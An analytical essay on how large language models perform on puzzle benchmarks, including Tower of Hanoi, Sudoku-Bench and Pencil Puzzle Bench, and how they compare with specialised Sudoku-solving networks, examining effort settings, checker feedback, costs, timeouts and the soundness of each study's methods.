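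The failures on impossible crossings necessarily disappeared, and so did the failure at three pairs. Nobody reran Apple's models alongside Gemini, so the failure at three pairs may have disappeared because Gemini is a better model than the ones Apple tested. The collapse at eight disks and the trouble with tightly constrained crossings remained.

### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

Apple put the algorithm in the prompt to try to separate knowledge of the algorithm from the ability to execute it. For Hanoi this probably worked, though the result supports a different conclusion from the one in the paper's title. The standard recursive solution is in many textbooks, and in another of Apple's excerpts Claude recites it unprompted while solving a two-disk puzzle. Supplying it again shouldn't help, so if performance stays the same, the difficulty is in executing the algorithm.

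The experiment was much weaker for checker jumping. The "algorithm" in Apple's prompt is to try every possible move from every position and backtrack from dead ends. The model still has to do the whole search, so it is unsurprising that the algorithm didn't help.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a more controlled version of the test. They gave three reasoning models a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle and asked for only the first c moves. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would be wrong, and the prompt included a rule for which disk to move. The rule uses the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so disk 3 moves. Accuracy still fell towards zero as c grew.

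They argue that this is noise. In their account, a transformer reading a long run of similar tokens gives a little weight to the wrong ones, and the small errors add up until one of them tips the output to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

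If r = 0.0001, for example, the model gets 98% of 50-move lists right, 63% of 100-move lists, 22% of 200-move lists and 6% of 400-move lists. The formula is the same at every length, even though the drop looks like a collapse on a chart.

The curve fits their Hanoi results and most of their other tasks well. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, and another version of the formula fits about equally well. But it does undermine a common argument from such charts. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reasoned beforehand that a model truly following an algorithm would decline gradually, while one matching patterns would fail abruptly. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, and again found sharp drops past a certain size. If small errors in following an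 algorithm can also produce an abrupt fall, we can't use the shape of the curve to determine which of the two a model is doing.

If the problem is mostly slips in execution, breaking the work into smaller pieces and checking each one should fix it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a system by Meyerson and colleagues that did this for Hanoi. For each move, the system calls the model several times, giving it only the current position, until one answer is far enough ahead in votes. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves, without an error. The replication had also split up the puzzle, but it asked for several moves at a time, apparently without voting.

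Pushkin and Abbé, who work at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found that voting isn't enough for checker jumping. They gave models a strategy that always leads to the shortest solution. OpenAI's o4-mini usually picked the right move but copied the board wrongly. Its usual error on the hardest steps was to drop one checker from a long row of identical ones, which left the board one cell too short. It repeated this error so consistently that adding votes only reinforced the wrong answer.

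When the votes disagree, their remedy is to have the model predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then vote on the move where those predictions overlap. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved all 50 puzzles with 15 checkers on each side, each of which takes 255 moves, the same as eight-disk Hanoi. It used nearly eight million tokens per puzzle, or about 31,000 per move. The model was given the strategy, and a program ran the votes. The result shows that a model can execute a long procedure with enough checking built around it, but not that it would finish in one reply.

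GPT-5.2 is also several releases old, and Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low reasoning effort. A current model at high effort would probably get further without help. An easy way to check would be to run one on Apple's original prompts, with the impossible puzzles removed.

### Choosing another way to answer

A person asked to write out 32,767 Tower of Hanoi moves by hand would probably refuse, or offer a program. Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI systems, made a similar argument about models in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. According to The Decoder's summary, he saw the drop in thinking tokens as good judgement by the model, which recognises that thousands of error-prone steps are a poor way to solve the problem and looks for an alternative. He also asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots have.

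Shojaee and colleagues answered with the example of a student who complains about having to solve an integral by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The researchers also noted that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model shows little by writing one.

Both sides are right about different questions. The Lua function is evidence that the model has learned the Hanoi procedure, or at least memorized code for it, and that it can express the answer compactly when asked. It is no evidence that the model can carry out 32,767 moves, because the computer running the function does that. Since the prompt asked for a program, it also doesn't show that the model would have written one unprompted. A variation whose program isn't in any textbook, such as starting from disks scattered over all three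 pegs, would test knowledge better.

Chan's explanation of the falling token counts works for the largest puzzles. With 13 or more disks, the full answer can't fit within the token limit, so stopping early is correct. With nine disks, the full list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens, so a model that stops thinking there has either estimated the length wrongly or stopped for some other reason. In another experiment, two copies of Gemini kept using tokens on puzzles they never solved, which suggests that the setup also matters.

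## Two puzzle benchmarks and the effect of effort, feedback and cost

Apple lengthened old puzzles until models failed. Two other benchmarks use puzzles by human setters, which can be hard because of their ideas as well as their length. Sudoku-Bench, from May 2025, consists mostly of Sudokus with unusual rules. Pencil Puzzle Bench, from March 2026, covers 20 kinds of puzzle and measures how much a model gains from more time to think and from a program that points out its mistakes.

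### A hundred Sudokus, most with unusual rules

Sakana AI (2025), a Japanese company, wanted the puzzles in its Sudoku-Bench to challenge even professional solvers. The benchmark has 15 4×4 grids, 15 6×6 grids and 70 9×9 grids. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are difficult ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, the company that named the game. The hosts of Cracking the Cryptic, a YouTube channel about solving Sudokus, chose the other 50.

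Many Sudoku variants start with few digits or none, so the solver can't begin with the simple deductions that solve a newspaper Sudoku. The solver first needs a "break-in", an insight into how the rules interact that yields the first digits. Seely and colleagues give the example of Ascension, which starts with an empty grid. Cells a chess knight's move apart must contain different digits, and the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base.

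Five of the circles form a chain, because the rules force each circle's digit to appear again on the next circle's arrow. The digits in the circles must therefore increase along the chain. The first is a sum of two digits and the second adds another digit to that, so the second is at least 1+2+3 = 6. Three larger digits follow it, so it must be 6, and the last three are 7, 8 and 9. An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in 35. None of the models tested made any progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon resorted to guessing.

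The models got every puzzle as text, with lines and circles described by coordinates, because even OpenAI's o3 had trouble reading a 9×9 grid from a picture. They couldn't use code, because a program can solve many of these puzzles, including Ascension, without finding the break-in.

Here is how many puzzles some of the models solved in a single reply:

| Model | 4×4 (of 15) | 6×6 (of 15) | 9×9 (of 70) | All 100 |
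|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 11 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best overall score was 14%, mostly from the smallest grids. One likely reason is that a model can solve a 4×4 puzzle by trial and error, since only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist. There are about 28 million completed 6×6 grids, and far too many 9×9 grids to search without insight.

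Gemini solved a 6×6 puzzle called Sumthings with some insight and some searching. Box borders cut each line in the puzzle into segments that must have equal sums, and one line has both a two-cell and a four-cell segment. Four different digits add up to at least 10, and two different digits from 1 to 6 add up to at most 11, so the sum must be 10 or 11. The same was true of another line, which left four combinations. Gemini ruled out two, then tried numbers in the other two until one combination worked.

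Seely and colleagues also had models attempt the puzzles over several turns, with an updated board after each. On 4×4 grids, four models did better this way than in a single reply and five did worse. On 6×6 grids, two models solved puzzles in a single reply, but none did over several turns. These results don't support the paper's claim that the feedback slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles.

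This isn't very surprising, since the updated board contains only digits the model has just written. The first wrong digit ends the run, so the model can't learn from a mistake. On 9×9 grids, the best average was 1.8 correct digits per puzzle.

In its first announcement, in March 2025, Sakana AI had instead reported that models often filled in nearly the whole grid before running into a contradiction, and that many then declared the puzzle impossible or underspecified. The two accounts are compatible, because an early wrong guess can appear legal until the grid is almost full.

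Scores have risen since. According to the newsletter Generative AI Art, GPT-5 solved 33% of the benchmark, about twice the previous best. The newsletter also calls GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9×9 puzzle there, but o3-mini had already solved two. GPT-5 at high effort still led in March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), with 80.0% on 4×4 grids (12 puzzles) and 25.7% on 9×9 grids (18 puzzles). The best score on 4×4 grids therefore rose by only one puzzle, while the best on 9×9 grids rose from 2 to 18. Neither report breaks down the solved 9×9 puzzles by type, so some or all of the 18 could be ordinary Nikoli Sudokus rather than variants.

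### The run that ended without a digit

Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details* includes three multi-turn runs in which o3-mini scored zero without writing a wrong digit. One was on a 6×6 puzzle with a single given digit and six coloured lines, each of which had to contain consecutive digits in any order. The model wrote several paragraphs of analysis and concluded that every empty cell still had more than one possible digit. Instead of a digit, it wrote inside the answer tags that it could make no forced placement. The script logged "invalid_action", recorded zero correct placements and ended the run. In another of the three runs, the model left the answer tags empty.

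The reply broke the rules of the test, because the prompt asked for at least one digit, but the cause was a reasoning error. The prompt had said that the puzzle had a unique solution and that the information was sufficient to find it. When the easiest eliminations yielded no digits, the model wrongly concluded that nothing could be deduced yet.

It seems right to count such a run as unsolved, but "invalid action" describes it poorly. The same label would presumably cover a model that deduced the right digit but typed it in the wrong format. Seely and colleagues had a better category, "Surrender", for a model that gives up when they sorted failures in the single-shot test.

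The test may also have encouraged o3-mini to give up. The prompt told it to commit to a digit only when it was confident. Before the board appears, the conversation also includes a short reply, attributed to the model, that promises to identify "cells with definite values". That reply is identical in all the published runs, so the script probably inserted it. A model that follows the approach in that reply will wait until it is certain. On an empty 4×4 grid, however, o3-mini placed all 16 digits at once, all correctly, after calling one of its steps "a natural choice".

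A fixed follow-up message such as "Place at least one digit" would have helped distinguish reluctance from inability without giving away anything about the puzzle. It might not have changed the score much, since o3-mini solved only one of the fifteen 6×6 puzzles in the single-shot test. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, if a model with tools stops too early, the program sends a similar message saying that the puzzle isn't complete and to keep going.

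### One model at five levels of effort

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) takes 15 puzzles of each of 20 common kinds from a pool of 62,231 on puzz.link, a Japanese community site. The kinds include Sudoku and Light Up, in which the solver places lamps to light every white cell without any lamp shining on another. A constraint-solving program confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. People on the site consider it bad manners to post answers, so contamination is less likely than with most puzzles from the web.

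In the single-shot test, the prompt contains the rules, a solved example and the puzzle as text. The model must reply with a list of the mouse clicks that would enter its solution on the website, such as a left click at column 3, row 5. A model could therefore work out the right solution and still fail by miscounting a column. Waugh's results have only one category for wrong answers, so they don't show how often this happened.

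GPT-5.2 took this test at five settings of reasoning effort, with the same 300 puzzles each time:

| Effort | Solved | Wrong | Call failed | Success rate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 299 | 0 | 0.33% | not given |
| Low | 7 | 293 | 0 | 2.3% | $0.07 |
| Medium | 28 | 272 | 0 | 9.3% | $0.47 |
| High | 62 | 235 | 3 | 20.7% | $1.07 |
| Extra high | 81 | 87 | 132 | 27.0% | $3.76 |

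Because only the effort setting changed, this comparison isolates the effect of effort unusually well. Waugh describes the rise as an 81-fold improvement, which is correct but depends on the single puzzle that GPT-5.2 solved without reasoning. If the model had solved two, the improvement would have been 40-fold. The rise of almost 27 percentage points is a better summary.

The last row is harder to interpret because 132 of the 300 calls returned no answer. (That is 44%, though the paper's text gives the failure rate as 35%.) All the failures came after one to four hours, most after two to three, which suggests that the provider's servers cut off long requests. Waugh counted the failed calls as unsolved.

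Of the 168 answers that came back, 81 (48%) were right. The 27.0% score fairly describes the service, because that is what a customer who paid for extra-high effort would have got. As a measure of the model's ability, 27.0% is probably too low, because the model had no chance to finish the puzzles that timed out, and 48% is probably too high, because a model tends to think longest about the puzzles it finds hardest, and those are most likely to time out.

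Raising effort from high to extra-high yielded 19 more solutions for about $807 more, or $42 per additional puzzle. Raising it from low to medium cost less than $6 per additional puzzle.

Waugh also looked at what made a puzzle hard. The number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in success rates, and the kind of puzzle explained 24%. The best single predictor, at 39%, was how much a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves. A repetitive solution shrinks a lot, and Waugh suggests that a model can extend its pattern, whereas an irregular solution needs a new decision at every step. This is only a correlation, but it fits with Gemini ferrying 100 pairs across a river by repeating one short routine.

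### What the checker adds

In the other test, the model has tools for making moves, checking the board, starting again and giving up. The checker reports which rule the board breaks and where, with messages such as "Two shaded cells are adjacent" or "Duplicate number in row". Because it compares the board with the rules and not with the solution, it doesn't flag a wrong digit until that digit breaks a rule, and the model may build on the error for many moves.

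Three comparisons use the same puzzles with and without tools:

| Model | Puzzles | Solved in one reply | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84 | 24 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 84 | 17 | 47 |

In Waugh's headline figures, Opus without extended thinking rose from 0.3% to 30.0%. The first figure is one success in 300 puzzles and the second covers only 30 of those puzzles, but the gain is just as large when the same puzzles are compared. GPT-5.2 rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, far more than luck could explain. Opus with extended thinking solved four more puzzles, which could easily be luck.

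Thinking and trial and error with feedback overlap, although Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes them as two distinct axes of capability. Without extended thinking, a single reply from Opus cost about $0.05 in computing and an attempt with tools cost $10.89, over 200 times as much. Some of that paid for written reasoning between moves, which is much like thinking for longer. With extended thinking but no tools, Opus solved 27.3% of the 300 puzzles. So the gain from 0 to 9 puzzles isn't all due to the checker. A tester could isolate the checker's effect by removing it and keeping the other tools, or by having it report only whether the puzzle is finished, but Waugh tried neither.

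There is a good case that the checker is fair. The tools copy the puzz.link website, whose own software does the checking, and all the models get the same tools. The checker applies rules that are already in the prompt, so it gives no hint about the particular solution. People who use models for real work also usually let them test what they have done, and a programmer wouldn't think less of a model for running its code and reading the error message.

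The checker is also not enough by itself. Of the 48 models tested with tools, 21 solved no puzzles, including GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking solved one of the 30 puzzles, while Opus 4.6 solved nine with the same tools. Opus 4.6 must have been better at using the feedback, deciding what to try next, or both.

Feedback from the checker arguably counts as help, because noticing that a step has gone wrong and working out where are part of solving a puzzle, and models are often bad at both. The checker would have immediately caught the two 2s that Gemini missed in a Sudoku column. The program also doesn't accept unfinished boards, which protects a model from confidently submitting a wrong answer, the most common failure on Sudoku-Bench.

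A model can also restart a puzzle as often as it likes until it reaches a limit of 5,000 moves. Approximate Labs shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving one puzzle after 214 tool calls and 62 resets, its only success in 30 puzzles without extended thinking. A solver with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 63 attempts. Sonnet may have learned from its failures, but this success alone doesn't show that it did.

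A program that tries moves blindly and undoes them when the checker reports an error could also solve any of these puzzles, given enough moves. Waugh doesn't report how many puzzles such a program would solve within the 5,000-move limit, which would be the most useful number for judging how much the checker's feedback helps.

GPT-5.2 solved 56.0% of these puzzles when software found its mistakes, and 20.2% when the model had to find them itself. For now, it is sensible to report the two scores separately, as ARC Prize does with its two setups for ARC-AGI-3.

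### Failed calls and unequal puzzle sets

The ranking of models with tools is less reliable than the comparisons within one model. Waugh tested 45 models on 30 puzzles of four kinds, and gave the three strongest 84 puzzles covering all 20 kinds. GPT-5.2 at high effort scored 36.7% on the small set, so it ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which scored 33.3% on the large one. These scores don't show which model would do better on the same puzzles.

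Waugh's table of leading models calculates gains by subtracting single-shot scores from tool scores, although Waugh warns beside the full results that the two come from different puzzle sets. The table lists a gain of 29.0 points for GPT-5.2, but the gain on matched puzzles was 35.7. Waugh also chose the four kinds of puzzle in the small set partly because they would make models try, check and revise, so feedback may help less on other puzzles.

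GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort again lost many runs to timeouts and provider interface failures. Waugh reports that these errors affected 27.8% of runs on the original set and 39.6% on the added puzzles. Overall, the model solved 47 puzzles, got 8 wrong and lost 29 to errors. Its 56.0% solve rate counts all 29 as unsolved.

Leaving out the failed runs would raise the score to 85%, but this is even more misleading than in the single-shot test. With tools, a run normally ends only when the model solves the puzzle, gives up or reaches the move limit. A model that never gives up can therefore have a perfect record among its completed runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking would score 100% this way, although it solved only 5 puzzles and lost 25 runs to errors.

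Two results for Claude Opus 4.6 give some idea of how many lost runs would have succeeded without the errors. The standard version solved 9 of 30 puzzles and lost 20 runs to errors. Another version, labelled "1m", apparently for a context window of a million tokens, completed all 30 runs and solved 11 puzzles. If the two versions are otherwise alike, most of the lost runs would have failed anyway. But this is one model with one run per puzzle, and GPT-5.2's lost runs may be different.

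For some models, a score of zero is weak evidence of ability. All 30 tool runs of Qwen3.5-397B failed at a recorded cost of $0, so the model seems never to have attempted the puzzles. Leaving its score blank would have been more accurate than reporting 0.0%, the same score as OpenAI's o1, which completed all 30 runs and solved none.

Waugh made no attempt to improve the prompts and calls both tests baselines. The instructions for the tool test say that the model's grade depends on using few tool calls and moves as well as on solving the puzzle, but the published success rates count only solutions. A model that checked its board less often because of these instructions would have lowered its score.

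Untuned prompts also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing, and Waugh takes this as confirmation that the ability is new and was not latent in them. GPT-4o solved none of the 300 puzzles in one reply and none of 30 with tools, so it was very bad at them under these prompts. But the experiment wasn't designed to test whether months of work on a better prompt would have helped.

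Some of the differences Waugh discusses are also too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine puzzles with tools at its default effort and seven at maximum effort, and Waugh concludes that higher effort doesn't always help. That may be true, but a gap of two puzzles in 30 is no evidence for it. Waugh acknowledges that every rate comes from a single run without error bars. There is also no human score to compare these rates with.

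### What a puzzle test costs

The samples are small largely because of cost. PyPI's *A benchmark for LLM reasoning with verifiable logic puzzles*, the download page for the benchmark's software, describes the 30-puzzle set as a "small subset for expensive agentic strategies". Sakana AI's multi-turn Sudoku-Bench results for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have gaps at 9×9 because running every puzzle would have cost too much.

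Among the ten models that did best with tools on Pencil Puzzle Bench, the average cost of one attempt ranged from $3.94 to $169.27. The cheapest and the most expensive were both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The $3.94 version used extended thinking and solved eight of 30 puzzles, while the $169.27 version, labeled "1m", solved seven. A larger context window allows much longer conversations, and if the program resends the whole conversation on every turn, the cost grows much faster than the number of turns.

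These figures are rough. The $3.94 is probably too low, because 22 of those 30 runs crashed and the records left out the tokens that crashed runs had already used. At $169.27 an attempt, 30 attempts would cost about $5,100, or $725 for each of the seven solutions. But an AI-written analysis attached to bluecoconut's *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a listing of the benchmark on a third-party showcase site, gives a maximum of $238 per success. If the $169.27 average covers only the ten runs that finished, the cost per solution would be about $242, close to that maximum.

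Attempts with tools are slow as well. Half of them took more than 17 minutes, the longest took 14.3 hours, and one conversation lasted 1,221 turns. At the average of 40 minutes per attempt, running 300 puzzles one after another would take more than eight days.

The project's 17,032 runs cost about $28,000, and most were cheap single replies. That paid for one attempt per puzzle, so the margins of error are wide. For example, nine successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 48%. Running GPT-5.2 with tools and extra-high effort on all 300 puzzles would cost about $2,900. Eight attempts at each puzzle, enough to see whether it solves the same ones consistently, would cost about $23,400, nearly as much as Waugh spent on all 51 models.

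A company that sells a model can afford to test it thoroughly, while an outsider usually has to settle for few puzzles, few repetitions or low effort. Outsiders can, however, afford single replies from cheap models. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, attempted all 300 puzzles for about 30 cents and solved 17, one fewer than GPT-5 solved at medium effort for about $54.

The flagship models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on either benchmark. The 56.0% from March is probably well below what current models can do, given how fast ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen since then. Checking this with single replies would not be very expensive, since one attempt at each of the 300 puzzles would cost about $1,100 at the price of GPT-5.2's extra-high setting.

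## Specialised Sudoku solvers compared with general models

When a chat model fails Sudoku under every prompt, its type of network may be unsuited to the task, or the model may never have learned it. More prompting won't show which explanation is right. Researchers can find out by training a small network of the same type only on Sudoku. If that network succeeds, the architecture doesn't explain the chat model's failure.

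### What a small network learned

Shah and colleagues used a 42-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Like a chat model, it writes one token at a time. The training texts contained only correct placements, each written as a row, a column and a digit, without the eliminations that led to them.

The full results show how much depended on the order in which the training texts filled the cells:

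| Order of cells in training | Cells right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Reading order | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| The solver program's order | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| The solver program's order, with five drafts | 98.0% | 94.2% |

In the last row, the network keeps the five partial solutions to which it assigns the highest probability, then returns the best one. No outside program checks the digits against the rules.

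The team then had the solver program choose each cell, so the network only had to supply the digit. The network trained in random order improved by about three percentage points. The one trained in solver order got 99.0% of cells right, so its remaining difficulty was mostly in finding the next cell to fill. It most often missed cells that their 3×3 box made easy to fill, perhaps because the training texts gave each cell's row and column but not its box.

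Shah and colleagues tested whether the network tracks which digits each empty cell could still hold, as people often do by pencilling them in. Partway through puzzles, they had it rank the digits for every empty cell, including cells it would not have chosen to fill next. If the solver program still allowed 2, 5 and 7 in a cell and the network's top three were 2, 5 and 9, the overlap was two-thirds. The average overlap was 93% with 35 cells filled and 99% with 75 filled.

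Nobody had trained the network on lists of candidates, so the overlap is good evidence that it works out which digits are possible. It's weaker evidence that the network eliminates digits as a person does. The figures cover only puzzles the network solved, and crossing out the digits already in a cell's row, column and box would presumably produce much of the overlap.

These results refute the claim that a network writing one token at a time can't solve Sudoku. But the team had removed every puzzle that its solver couldn't finish with seven human strategies, over a third of the original three million, so the network never had to guess and backtrack.

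### Training a network to backtrack

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos lifted that restriction in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*. They used the same 42-million-parameter design but wrote each move as a single token, so 379 means a 9 in row 3, column 7.

Their training texts follow a fixed routine. The solver fills every cell that the two simplest deductions force. When it gets stuck, it writes a token to mark this, numbers its guess, and puts a possible digit in a cell. Then it goes back to the simple deductions. If they lead to a contradiction, it writes a "dead end" token and tries another digit in the guessed cell. The network can't delete the failed attempt, so the last digit it writes for each cell counts as its answer.

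The network solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles after about a week of training on one graphics card. Shah and colleagues' network solved 67.2% of similar, unfiltered puzzles.

A second version makes one guess and starts again if the guess doesn't lead to a full solution. It solved 99.8% of the puzzles, because nearly every random Sudoku has some cell whose digit, once known, lets the simple deductions finish the grid. This version also has an extra scratch area of 81 tokens that can all draw on one another, which an ordinary language model doesn't allow, so the 98.9% result is cleaner evidence about the ordinary architecture.

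### An appendix in which every chat model failed

The same paper includes a test of chat models, none of which solved a puzzle. Giannoulis and colleagues wrote each Sudoku as one line of 81 digits, as nine lines of nine, and as a list of three-digit numbers giving row, column and digit. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 1,000 puzzles in each format. Three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) attempted only 10 in each, because they averaged between three and a half and eleven minutes per puzzle.

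The format affected how many cells a model got right, but no format was best for both general models. GPT-4o got 46% of cells right with the single line and 28% with the list, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the list, at 44%.

Zero successes in 1,000 attempts rules out a true success rate above about 0.3% with this prompt, while zero in 10 rules out only rates above about 26%. Pooling the three formats gives each reasoning model 30 attempts and lowers the 26% limit to about 10%, but only if the attempts were independent, which they weren't if the same ten puzzles appeared in every format.

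The tables also leave out o1, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giannoulis and colleagues report that these models wrote intermediate steps until the run ended and never gave a final grid. This is a failure to answer, but the researchers don't state a token limit or effort setting, so it's hard to know whether the models were stuck or just needed more tokens.

A bigger problem is that the prompt required human techniques and banned algorithms such as backtracking, yet the paper criticises the reasoning models for being unable to backtrack after a mistake. The small trained network reached 98.9% by guessing and backtracking, which a model that obeyed the prompt would have avoided. The appendix therefore shows that the reasoning models couldn't solve Sudoku by human-style logic under these instructions, but not how they would have done if they had also been allowed to guess and backtrack.

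### Very hard Sudokus

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence that solves Sudoku without writing tokens. The network holds the whole grid in an internal state, updates that state many times, and then outputs all 81 digits. One part of the network updates often and another rarely, an arrangement modelled on the brain.

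They tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection they assembled from puzzles that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. A good solver program has to take back an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.45 for the handmade puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, although most chat models fail those too. A puzzle can evidently be hard for a chat model but easy for a search program.

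The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, solved 55.0% of the test puzzles after training on 1,000 puzzles and reshuffled copies of them. The paper's abstract mentions the 1,000 examples and then calls the model's performance on complex Sudokus "nearly perfect", but that result came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, revises the notes several times, then revises the answer, and repeats the cycle. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of about 423,000 test Sudokus. This version was so specialised that it solved no mazes, even when trained on them. A variant with attention, the component that lets a transformer relate any two positions, solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus.

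Repeated revision seems to matter more than the brain-inspired arrangement. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), an ordinary transformer with no fast and slow parts, run in a loop, solved 51.4% of 500 similar puzzles at its best point in training. A high score doesn't mean that a network solves puzzles as a person would. Ren and Liu found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail a puzzle with just one empty cell. They concluded that the model was guessing, and raised its score to 96.9% partly by having it guess more often.

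Both 2025 papers report a score of 0.0% for DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini at high effort, but these results are not independent, because Jolicoeur-Martineau took the numbers from Wang and colleagues. In their evaluation section, Wang and colleagues say only that they tested the chat models through each company's API, and they give neither the prompt nor the number of puzzles.

The label "8K" beside Claude suggests a limit of about 8,000 tokens. If each of 22 failed guesses led to ten placements and each placement took 30 tokens, the failed guesses alone would use 6,600 tokens. The scores of zero may well be accurate, since these puzzles are harder than the ones in the appendix. But they come from comparing networks trained on Sudoku with models that were given a prompt, and nobody outside the team can tell how good the prompt was.

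Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer to give the whole grid in one pass. It solved none of the puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, and 16.9% of them after training on 3.8 million. This is good evidence that one pass isn't enough, but a chat model that writes out its reasoning makes thousands of passes.

### Kona and the ban on code

In late January 2026, the company Logical Intelligence put a Sudoku contest on its website between its own model, Kona, and several chat models. Visitors could enter a puzzle or load a random hard one. The company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that after about a week, Kona had solved 96.2% of its puzzles in an average of 0.3 seconds. The chat models together had solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%.

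Kona is an energy-based model, which means it gives every complete candidate grid a number, called its energy. The energy is low when the grid obeys the rules and high when it breaks them. The model then changes the grid to lower its energy.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, published an academic model of this type. If x is the puzzle, z the model's current internal draft and E the energy, each step is roughly

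z ← z − α∇E(z; x),

where ∇E is the direction in which energy rises fastest and α sets the size of the step. The model stops when the slope is nearly flat. If it has produced several drafts, it keeps the one with the lowest energy. With 1.8 million parameters it solved 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, so Kona's score is quite believable.

The comparison with chat models is less convincing. Logical Intelligence turned off code execution because a chat model would otherwise write a brute-force solver in Python, which would demonstrate coding rather than reasoning. The demonstration page describes using such a solver as a way to "cheat". The ban also applied to Kona but did not handicap it, because Kona works on the grid directly.

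The ban on code execution suits a test of deduction in text. But Logical Intelligence, which sells Kona and calls it the first commercial energy-based reasoning model, uses the result to argue that companies shouldn't trust chat models with industrial control systems or financial transactions. A company choosing a product would leave code execution on. Joshua8 AI's *A More Detailed Look at ‘Even a Screw Works as a Nail’* (2025), a write-up of an earlier puzzle test, recommends letting models use code from the start for this kind of problem.

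TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* defends the ban on code by arguing that code works only because Sudoku's rules are precise enough to turn into an algorithm. Many real problems lack such rules, but that also makes Sudoku a poor stand-in for them, with or without code.

Logical Intelligence also attributes the gap between 96% and 2% to "an inherent structural limitation" of language models that more computing or more Sudoku puzzles can't fix. But Giannoulis and colleagues had already trained a network with an ordinary language-model design on more Sudoku puzzles and reached 98.9%. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the gap, although their random puzzles may have been easier than Kona's, which the company describes only as "hard".

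How much training Kona had is unclear. The company writes that it did not train Kona on solved puzzles, and that Kona instead learned the structure of the constraints. It adds that in a separate experiment the model learned from solutions with half the digits hidden. TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a September podcast episode in which the company's chief strategy officer promoted Kona to businesses. It describes energy-based models as trained on a dataset for the task at hand. In any case, Kona had learned Sudoku specifically, unlike its rivals.

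The chat models also had little time. They took up to 90 seconds before giving a wrong answer or timing out. The company doesn't state their reasoning effort, and changing that setting moved GPT-5.2's score on Pencil Puzzle Bench from under 1% to 27%. The 2% fairly describes chat models that have to answer quickly without code, but it probably understates what the same models could do with more time.

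### Two small tests by outsiders

Joshua8 AI's *Sudoku Night* (2025) describes a test of 79 models on one "easy" New York Times Sudoku, with no code and a limit of five minutes. The tester's wife solved the same puzzle with a pencil in 59 seconds. Seven models solved it, 50 gave a wrong grid, 14 ran out of time and eight gave no answer.

The article describes the puzzle as having 30 clues, but the printed grid has 38. Giannoulis and colleagues print an example puzzle with 24 clues.

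Each of the 79 models had one attempt at one puzzle, and seven (8.9%) succeeded. This isn't the success rate of any single model, and a different selection of models could have produced a very different percentage. Many of the models were small enough to run on a single computer, and five of the seven successes came from variants of two models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-120b.

The solving times are more useful. Five of the seven successful models took more than 90 seconds. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, took 158 seconds on this easy puzzle and also competed against Kona. If that contest stopped models at about 90 seconds, Gemini might have failed even an easy puzzle.

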